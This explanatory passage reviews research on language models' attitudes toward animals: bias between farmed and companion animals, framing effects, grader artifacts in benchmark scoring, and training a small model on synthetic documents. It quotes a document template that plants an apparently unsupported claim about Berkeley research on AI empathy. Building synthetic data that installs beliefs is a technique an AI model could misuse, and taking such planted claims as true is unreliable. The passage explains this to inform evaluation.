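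Models also treat farmed animals differently from other animals when they write. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked them to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models went along with the sentence an average of 54.9% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, and objected 78.7% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. Euphemisms appeared in 67% of the continuations about farmed animals and 12.7% of those about the other animals.

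Other results are mixed. Models scored as less speciesist than people on a questionnaire, between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7 against a human average of about 3.6. They had no preference between a human and a chimpanzee with the same mental capacities. But when asked whom to save from a sinking boat, they nearly always chose one human over 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than people. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less biased just by choosing the test.

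### Why a better score would not validate a correction

A chatbot retrained on corrected ratings could score higher on one of these tests for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth about animals.

When Brazilek and colleagues told the same models that they worked for an ethical travel company that cared about people, animals and places, their rate of avoiding harmful bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points (48 on average), although they had learned nothing new about camels or dolphins. Models also more often avoided activities for which criticism of animal treatment made up a larger share of public discussion (rank correlation 0.58). That could explain why they avoided dolphin swims but booked the marine park, although both keep marine mammals in captivity. Public attention is a poor guide to how much an animal suffers, though the correlation is uncertain because it covers only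 13 activities.

A score can change even when the model doesn't. Lu, Luong and Chen (2026) report in *MANTA* that one model's average rose from about 0.21 to 0.645 in early runs of a test because they had replaced a right-or-wrong scoring rule with a continuous one. The AI graders also rewarded style. On questions without a factual answer, they scored structured, abstract answers 0.47 to 0.71 points higher (out of 1) than plain answers with the same meaning. Giving the graders a fixed list of criteria removed this advantage.

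A more basic problem is that these tests reward movement in one direction. A model that condemned all 1,009 statements would get a perfect score for moral condemnation, but no measurement of animals shows that 100% is the right figure. The developer who corrected Gus's motive twice would probably score better than the one who corrected it once, because the twice-corrected chatbot would recommend straw more often. To find out whether the corrected beliefs are more accurate, a developer would have to compare them with new pig observations that were not used in the correction.

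### Training on documents instead of ratings

Developers can also change how a model treats animals without asking raters. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small language model on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that associated concern for animals with good results. It scored 76.8% on their ANIMA benchmark, compared with 40.4% for a copy trained on compassionate answers to questions. The documents contained about 5.1 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about compassion, compared with 0.19 million in the answers, so the document format may not explain the higher score.

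The advantage didn't last. After further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. Ordinary training also raised the score of a model with no special training about animals from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, apparently because the model became better at answering questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that nobody had checked the AI grader's judgments against those of human experts.

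This route avoids raters' mistakes about pigs, but it gives the designers even more control. One template for the documents included the claim that recent research at Berkeley had shown that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities. The model learns whatever claims the documents contain, true or false. The developer can't report a corrected and an uncorrected version, because there are no raters' beliefs or weights to compare with the result. Outsiders can still inspect the documents if the developer publishes them, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh did.
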